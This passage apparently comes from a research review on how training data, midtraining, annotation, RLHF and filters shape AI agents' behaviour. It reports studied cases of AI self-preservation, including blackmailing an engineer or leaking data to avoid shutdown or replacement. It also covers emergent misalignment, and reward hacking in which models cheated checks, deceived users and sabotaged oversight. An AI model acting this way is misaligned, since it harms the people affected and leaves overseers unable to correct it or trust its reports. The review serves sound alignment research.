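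The experiment also can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the rest of the base model, since OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, and comparing them gave a similar result, but with only six models. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the division by base model would fit best by chance one time in ten.

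All these models are small by current standards and date from 2024 or earlier. The 12 main models were each fine-tuned on only about 350,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Models behind commercial agents now get much more training after pretraining, which could leave less of the base model's pattern.

### Changing only the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the corpus by comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture and differed only in their pretraining text about AI. They suspected that a model trained on many accounts of deceptive AI systems would act deceptively when a prompt told it that it was an AI assistant.

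The baseline model trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For a second model, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. Two more models trained on the full corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. These documents showed AI systems facing a high-stakes decision and behaving well in one set and badly in the other.

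The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want, such as hiding information to avoid being shut down. The researchers drew 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and had written synthetic documents about the situations in them. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no synthetic documents about those.

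| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The drop was similar on the article and textbook scenarios, which shows that the model learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. The article scenarios alone would be weak evidence of this, because the model was trained on roughly 2,800 documents about each one.

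Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 9 per cent. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25. The model with bad examples unexpectedly did better than the baseline, which may be because its earlier exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

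Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training gave most of the benefit without a new pretraining run. The finished model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples were present throughout, and its training used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, and the model that saw them throughout training dropped from 66 to 55 per cent on questions about everyday physical situations. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so the researchers could not repeat the runs with other seeds. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is much larger than the seed effects in the fine-tuning studies described earlier, but the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could easily be due to chance.

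In the test, the model made one choice between two written options. An agent has to recognise for itself that it faces a decision, often after many tool calls, and its prompt doesn't label any action as misaligned.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same synthetic documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and gave a third neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the documents' effect.

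As expected, the copy trained on good examples did best on the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, partly because all three already chose well most of the time.

The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. In a varied set of chat tests, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them, and whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour made little difference on most tests. On a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better. One possible explanation is that any documents about AI misbehaviour make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily in later training.

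The agentic tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. They also checked for covert rule-breaking, such as falsifying logs. Averaged over these tests, the three copies did not differ significantly. The copy with good examples was the best at avoiding falsified logs and the worst at checking long documents. These results matter more to someone deploying an agent than the multiple-choice scores do, and they suggest that training on general stories about good AI may have no reliable effect on what an agent does.

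### Documents that explain the rules

Researchers at Anthropic have had better results with documents about the specific principles they want a model to follow. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, which is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that showed that behaviour.

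In the simplest experiment, the researchers wrote two specifications that favoured cream cheese over Brie, one because cream cheese is affordable and the other because it is American. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, which expressed the preferences without mentioning either reason. Asked about other subjects, the copy trained on the affordability specification preferred affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

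The fine-tuning examples fit both reasons, so the earlier documents influenced which one the model generalised. A shop's fine-tuning data can be similarly ambiguous. If staff refund every customer in the sample conversations, a model could learn that the shop is generous or that it refunds only damaged goods. These lessons would lead it to act differently when a customer just dislikes a lamp.

Li and colleagues tested an email agent that discovers the company may replace it and can leak confidential data or endanger an employee to prevent this. With midtraining and fine-tuning together, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, lowered the rates to 48 and 14 per cent. These are averages over four training seeds, so they are less likely to depend on one lucky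 run.

Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, but its advantage can disappear when fine-tuning data are plentiful. With the largest amount of data, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with or without midtraining, as long as the fine-tuning examples included reasoning.

The content of the specification also affected behaviour. Some models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 per cent of the time when the specification contained only rules, 12 per cent when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2 per cent when they explained the reasons instead.

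In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a similar method, known as constitutional midtraining, on Anthropic's own models. They trained the models on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, mixed with fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

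One proposed explanation for Claude's original misbehaviour is that its safety training consisted mostly of chat, so in an unfamiliar agentic setting it fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that fine-tuning had tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character and left other tendencies from the corpus in place.

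The 19 per cent is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model always blackmails in a few situations or occasionally in all of them. A developer could find and fix the first problem much more easily.

Training on conversations can also produce this improvement. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour on a group of similar tests from 22 per cent to nearly zero with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas. They recommend combining this training with changes to the corpus because the gains added up.

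Google DeepMind adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026 and got more modest results. Midtraining improved behaviour on most of the safety tests, while fine-tuning on synthetic conversations improved it somewhat on all of them. The team spent many weeks without a positive result from midtraining, often because the model lost other abilities. Starting from a base model instead of a fine-tuned one seemed to help.

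Early versions of the midtrained Gemini could list the intended traits when asked but did not reliably act on them in conversation. Synthetic data also taught some traits too broadly. One model, fine-tuned on examples of asking users to clarify vague requests, asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the data set contained too few questions that the model should simply answer.

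### When a few fine-tuning examples point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well such tendencies hold up when later data conflict with them in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Under one set of principles, the Charter, the clerk follows rules about qualifications and fair turns and ignores price, while under the other, Coin, it picks the cheapest crew.

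The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one set of principles or the other. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both sets of principles led to the same choice. In later cases where the two sets led to different choices, the Charter model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time and the Coin model picked the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. So far, the result agrees with the cheese experiment.

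The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured the opposite principle. The Charter model then followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the Coin model picked the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the altered Charter model's answers still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

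The model's behaviour was harder to change than the figure of 2 per cent suggests, because the other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both principles. The 164 replacements were therefore the only fine-tuning evidence about which principle to follow, and they all favoured the same one. Even so, a company could easily include that many inconsistent examples by accident. If 2 per cent of a shop's sample conversations show staff refusing valid refunds to save money, and the rest don't reveal any motive, the agent could learn to put cost first.

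Midtraining also worked less well than demonstrating the behaviour in fine-tuning. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven deciding rules, and all the models learned those five with or without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining on the Charter raised correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent for the smaller Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when the midtraining documents also lacked worked examples of the two rules and only described them. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the rules made the models less likely to use the others.

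Baines and colleagues also repeated parts of the work by Li and colleagues. They ran the cheese experiment on six models, with two values for each, and checked whether midtraining and fine-tuning together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This was clearly true in six of the twelve cases, marginally true in one and not established in the other five.

The email-agent result held up better. With no conflicting examples, the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 6 per cent of cases, close to the original figure. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, the rate rose to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model without midtraining. At 20 per cent, the midtrained model took harmful actions as often as the original instruction-tuned model. Midtraining therefore gave real but incomplete protection against a small amount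 of contradictory data.

### Why the results disagree

The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they emphasise different tests. In OpenAI's blackmail scenario, both copies trained on extra documents behaved substantially better than the copy without them, and the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best. This matches Anthropic's finding on the same kind of test. OpenAI's negative result comes from other agentic tasks, such as the impossible coding problems, which are less like anything in the documents.

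Later training also differed. The reinforcement learning in OpenAI's test rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, and the model had no safety training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the benefit of their documents lasted through it. Training that rewards the behaviour that the documents encourage should preserve their effect, while training on unrelated tasks may remove it. An experiment by Baines and colleagues supports this explanation. When they taught Gemma 4 the ambiguous crew assignments by imitation, midtraining increased Charter-following by 34 per cent. When they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 per cent, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

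The documents also differed. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AI systems in general, whereas the Anthropic teams described the values of the model they were training, gave reasons for them, and followed up with matching conversations. The results for undemonstrated Charter rules suggest that these conversations account for much of the effect. Pressure in the test may also matter, since Baines and colleagues cite another study of constitutional midtraining in which the gains were weaker after fine-tuning when a model had to resist pressure or resolve a conflict.

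No experiment has varied all these factors together, and chance probably explains some of the disagreement. Baines and colleagues used a single seed for most of their results, and their main setting is an invented game. The difference in later training seems the best-supported explanation, because Baines and colleagues changed the training method while keeping the documents and task the same.

### Removing knowledge

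Removing text works much better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms could then go to a small classifier, which checked whether the content was really a concern. This two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining corpus.

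The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the full and filtered corpora. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they could not compare a list of answers. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on unrelated knowledge and common sense.

The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, over 10,000 training steps, and the models remained more resistant to relearning it than models with other safeguards. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it quickly failed even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did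 not change the filtered models' scores.

Adding false information was less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added these versions late in training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because the models still became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing individual tokens about medicine reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of about 7,000. Fine-tuning could still teach the filtered models how to behave when users asked about medicine.

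Tice and colleagues used the same unfiltered base as O'Brien and colleagues and a similar kind of word list, yet removing text about AI only lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent. This is probably because a model can't recall a specialised fact without the relevant text, but it still has to choose an action in every scenario and can draw on everything it has read about people, companies and rivalry. Unlike removing text, adding examples of good behaviour gives the model an alternative to imitate.

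Even when filtering keeps knowledge out of the model, an agent can get it from its tools. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. So a developer who removes a subject from the corpus but gives the agent web search still has to control what the search returns.

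## What do human annotations fix, and what do they leave open?

Human annotations can make an agent's behaviour repeatable where annotators agree, or where training pushes the model hard towards the majority's choice. They leave the agent's behaviour open in situations that the guidelines and examples don't cover. Training data on a narrow subject can also change behaviour that no annotator considered.

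### From guidelines to a reward model

The standard method became widely known through InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, gave them written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

The training data included demonstrations, which are sample replies that the contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. As in pretraining, the model learned to imitate the mix of responses in the data, so it picked up the contractors' inconsistency along with their skill.

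The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's replies to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. Four ranked replies give six pairwise comparisons, and nine give 36. These comparisons trained a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two replies, r_A and r_B, into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

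Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A, the average loss on this comparison is

−0.7 × log P − 0.3 × log(1 − P)

This is smallest when P is 0.7, which requires a reward gap of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gap matters, because adding the same number to both scores doesn't change P.

In the last stage, the model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. Human judgement influenced this stage only through the reward model.

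### How a divided vote becomes fixed behaviour

The last stage doesn't simply maximise the reward. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with:

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / starting probability)

The penalty weight, β, sets how close the tuned model must stay to the starting model. Without a penalty, the model would maximise its score by giving the top-scoring reply every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this would happen even if only 51 per cent of annotators preferred that reply.

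With a penalty, training reaches its optimum when shifting a little probability from one reply to another no longer improves the total. At that point, reward − β × log(new probability / starting probability) is the same for every reply. For two replies, this means

new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A, and the starting model gives A and B equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, the tuned model's odds of picking A are e^0.85, or 2.33 to 1, so it picks A 70 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and it picks A more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The last two columns below give the results for a starting model that picks A only 1 per cent of the time.

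| Penalty weight | Picks A, from 50% at the start | Two runs agree | Picks A, from 1% at the start | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 2% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 74% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 97% | 41% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.96% | 98% | 96% |

The same divided vote can therefore lead to varied or fixed behaviour, depending on how strong the optimisation is. But stronger optimisation doesn't always make an agent more repeatable. If the starting model nearly always refuses refunds and annotators mostly favour granting them, moderate training can produce an agent that grants refunds about half the time.

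Uneven starting points seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of replies to the same prompt in two small models, the starting model often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability. Differences in length may explain this, since each added token lowers a reply's probability. The formula also describes a model trained to completion, and developers who stop early leave the model closer to where it started.

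Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that turns a 70–30 vote into a 70–30 split in the model's replies. In practice, it reduced the mismatch between the models and the reward scores by 29 to 41 per cent. Reproducing the split suits a model that should reflect a range of opinions, but it would be a fault in a refund agent. With a 70–30 split, two customers with the same cracked lamp would get different answers 42 per cent of the time.

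### How often annotators agree

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3 per cent. If annotators had split in the same proportion on every comparison, 72.6 per cent agreement would mean a vote of about 84 to 16. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 72 per cent agreement for summaries. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

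Later studies show that agreement between annotators varies with the task. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large sets of comparisons between chatbot replies, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used answers from six models, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) used replies in dementia-care conversations. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used reasoning paths that annotators compared on four set criteria.

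The scores below correct for agreement by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The studies used slightly different formulas, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What annotators compared | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.12 |
| Chatbot replies, MultiPref | 0.27 |
| Chatbot replies, HelpSteer2 | 0.39 |
| Answers from six models | 0.47 |
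| Dementia-care replies | 0.52 |
| Reasoning paths, on four set criteria | 0.71 |

Some of this disagreement is mild. Among the annotators who compared answers from six models, 63 per cent of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer. When both annotators preferred one answer, they usually picked the same one. The score of 0.47 leaves out a sixth annotator, who agreed with the others least.

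Expert annotators can disagree even more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model replies about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated, below the 0.40 that researchers typically treat as a minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where consistent behaviour matters greatly.

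Interviews showed that the psychiatrists applied different clinical approaches. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average steadier, but it might be a compromise none of them would use with a patient.

Annotators also change their answers when they repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed ten people the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons, but in only 58.6 per cent of those where they had first called one reply slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that slight preferences are often close to random.

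In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators whose ratings were most inconsistent, which changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing annotators who made purely random errors would probably have changed fewer verdicts. The researchers argue that some annotators have no real opinion on a question but answer because the task requires it.

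Reward models don't accurately reflect all this disagreement. The gap of 0.85 holds only if the model learns from every vote, but developers often keep only the majority's choice, which turns a 70–30 vote into 100–0. In *Diverging Preferences*, reward models scored replies about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when training included every vote.

One reward model, Skywork, gave its preferred reply an average probability of 76 per cent on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a gap of that size would make an agent that started out equally likely to give either reply choose the same one more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The agent would be very repeatable, but its choice would come from quirks of the reward model instead of from the annotators.

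### What guidelines leave undecided

Annotators in *Diverging Preferences* disagreed on which reply was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref comparisons and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting the mildest differences. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers examined, the length of the replies contributed to 38 per cent of cases in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2, an unclear request to 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in the replies to 14 and 24 per cent. The instructions had therefore left most annotators to judge by personal taste.

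For example, a shop's guideline might tell annotators to prefer replies that offer refunds for damaged goods. One annotator may count a hairline crack under a lamp's base as damage, while another may not. The training data would then contain both answers, although both annotators followed the guideline.

Guidelines can also contain principles that conflict, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms then have to use their own discretion. InstructGPT's contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues left the harder decisions about such conflicts for later work.

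In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

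Much of that divergence reflects differences between companies, so the researchers also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five failed to comply clearly on 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1 per cent of requests where their answers were very different. The researchers traced many of these cases to contradictions or unclear wording in the specification. Three models judged compliance, including OpenAI's o3, itself one of the five tested. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time.

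Better guidelines can remove some disagreement before labelling starts. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking draft guidelines against a list of common weaknesses before experts see them, because experts' time is expensive. The high score for reasoning paths also suggests that precise criteria help. But the psychiatrists also had a rubric, and it didn't settle their differences about treatment. A shop manager can decide whether a hairline crack counts as damage and write the rule down, but a hospital can't resolve a clinical dispute so easily.

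### Annotators' taste for typical text

When two replies are equally correct, annotators tend to prefer the more conventional one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found this in 6,874 pairs of replies with equal ratings for correctness. They measured how typical each reply was by the probability that a base model gave it, and described the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

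Their estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the optimum from the previous derivation shows what happens to replies of equal quality:

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and a 60–40 split between two equally good replies becomes 94–6. These numbers are only illustrative, because α was estimated from helpfulness ratings and per-token probabilities, and a real reward model uses a different scale.

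They also measured how much variety a model loses at each stage of training. They scored the diversity of poems as 1 minus their average similarity in meaning, expressed as a percentage. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the score fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after training on demonstrations, and to 10.8 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

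Demonstrations caused the larger drop in points, so preference labels are not the only cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that demonstrations can make outputs more or less varied, depending on the model and data. Particular examples can also visibly affect outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

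The tuned Tulu model can still produce some of the lost variety. When the researchers asked it for several poems with a probability for each, the diversity score rose to about 30 per cent. Developers therefore can't assume that behaviour that looks fixed under one prompt will stay fixed under another.

Narrowing can be too strong for a higher temperature to undo. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same one. For some sets of options, the top option's score exceeded the runner-up's by more than 14, which makes it over a million times as likely at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

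*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in 100 open-ended requests from real users. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were also similar.

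That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20 to 32 per cent of reply pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the replies compared time to a river.

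Neither study compared the models with their own base versions, so the Tulu results are better evidence that post-training causes the narrowing. All these tests used text instead of tool calls. The same mechanism should make an agent's decisions more repeatable, but the agent would favour the typical decision even when a customer's case is unusual.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of its examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, and Nature later published the work.

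The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose seemed to matter more than the code itself.

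An effect this rare is easy to miss. If each answer had a 6 per cent chance of being misaligned, a test of ten answers would find no misalignment 54 per cent of the time. Real rates vary between questions, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict its score on each question afterwards.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects, and not just on code, can cause emergent misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment.

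Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and bad examples make it more likely to write like a malicious one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into individual features, and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

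Nadaf tested a related explanation on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He compared the model's internal activity under prompts that described the same speaker as either reckless or cautious, and isolated the directions in which the activity differed. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical safeguard.

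He didn't reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security course. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the course version. How much apparent purpose matters may therefore depend on the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which could happen alongside a shift towards malicious ones.

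Developers may be able to predict and limit how bad behaviour spreads from one subject to another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the amount of bad behaviour in one subject, such as medical advice, predicted the amount in another, such as home repairs. The relationship was similar across model families and sizes. When the researchers updated only the last three layers, the model could learn the medical examples without the unsafe behaviour spreading. Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect of the insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples.

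Ordinary human data seem less risky than the data in these experiments. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same material did. A shop that trains its agent on real staff conversations is probably safer in this respect than one that uses synthetic versions, though the agent would still learn bad habits about refunds from the staff's mistakes.

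### Labels from models and automatic checks

Models now do much of the work that InstructGPT's contractors did. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* notes that models provide much of the training signal when developers train a model to follow a written specification. Their exact share would be hard to define, since people may write one guideline that a model then applies to millions of replies.

Model-written labels can match human judgement fairly well. In the dementia-care study, they matched the majority of three human raters on 81.3 per cent of 400 comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a model matched the majority on 72.0 per cent of the arguments, while pairs of people agreed on 56.0 per cent. That comparison favours the model, because a majority vote is less erratic than one person's choice. But in 84.1 per cent of direct comparisons with individual annotators, the model agreed with the rest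 of the group at least as often as the annotator did.

Using one model as the annotator makes the training data more consistent because it reads the guidelines roughly the same way for every example, but it also repeats its mistakes. If it never counts a hairline crack as damage, thousands of labels will teach the agent to refuse customers whose items have one, and there will be no second annotator whose disagreement could reveal the mistake. The three judges that applied OpenAI's specification often reached different verdicts, so replacing the labelling model can also change the next version of the agent, even if the guidelines stay the same.

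Developers can have several models label the same data and keep only the labels on which the models agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) did this for grammar corrections. Where human annotators reached a consensus, unanimous model labels matched it 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 57.9 per cent when the models disagreed. The test covered only 100 pairs, but the method probably removes bad labels. It also removes many borderline cases, so the agent gets less guidance on the requests where its behaviour is most likely to vary.

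For mathematics, code and some tool calls, a program can replace the annotator by checking the result. Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 when the refund agent looks up the order and pays the right amount, and 0 otherwise. With this reward gap of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of passing by e^10, or about 22,000.

An automatic check makes an agent's behaviour repeatable only in the details it examines. Two replies that both pass get the same reward, so at the optimum their relative odds are the same as in the starting model. If the check accepts both a card refund and store credit, and the starting model was equally likely to choose either, the tuned agent will still choose between them at random.

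A model can also learn to pass the check without doing the task. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat this way on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but the models deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

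## What can filters before and after the model guarantee?

Filters, which check or change what enters or leaves the model, are either fixed rules or learned classifiers. A fixed rule can guarantee one exact property, such as a maximum refund, whatever the model writes, while a learned classifier only makes a property likely. An agent can still behave differently from run to run with either kind of filter, and some filters make its results less repeatable.

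### Fixed rules

A permission list names the tools an agent may use. When the model writes a tool call, the software runs the tool only if its name is on the list. A spending limit checks an amount instead, as when a shop's payment code rejects every refund above 50 dollars.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, recommends enforcing important constraints in the software wherever possible instead of relying on the model to obey its prompt. Stating a refund limit in the prompt might make excessive refunds very rare, but a check in the payment code rules them out.

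The guarantee covers only what the rule checks. A limit on single refunds doesn't prevent two refunds of 40 dollars for the same lamp, so the software also needs a running total for each order. If the agent can also issue store credit through another tool, the total must include that credit. The agent must also be unable to edit the rule. Mandl and colleagues set this condition for coding agents, which could otherwise change the tests their code has to pass.

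A permission list makes the agent's choice repeatable only if it allows a single action. If the list allows both refunds and escalations, the model's random sampling still determines which one the customer gets.

### How an output grammar works

An output grammar is a formal description of every text that the software will accept, such as an action name followed by an amount. The serving software enforces it while the model writes. Before each draw, it works out which tokens could continue the text towards a valid ending and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the forbidden tokens a probability of zero, and the permitted ones share the total:

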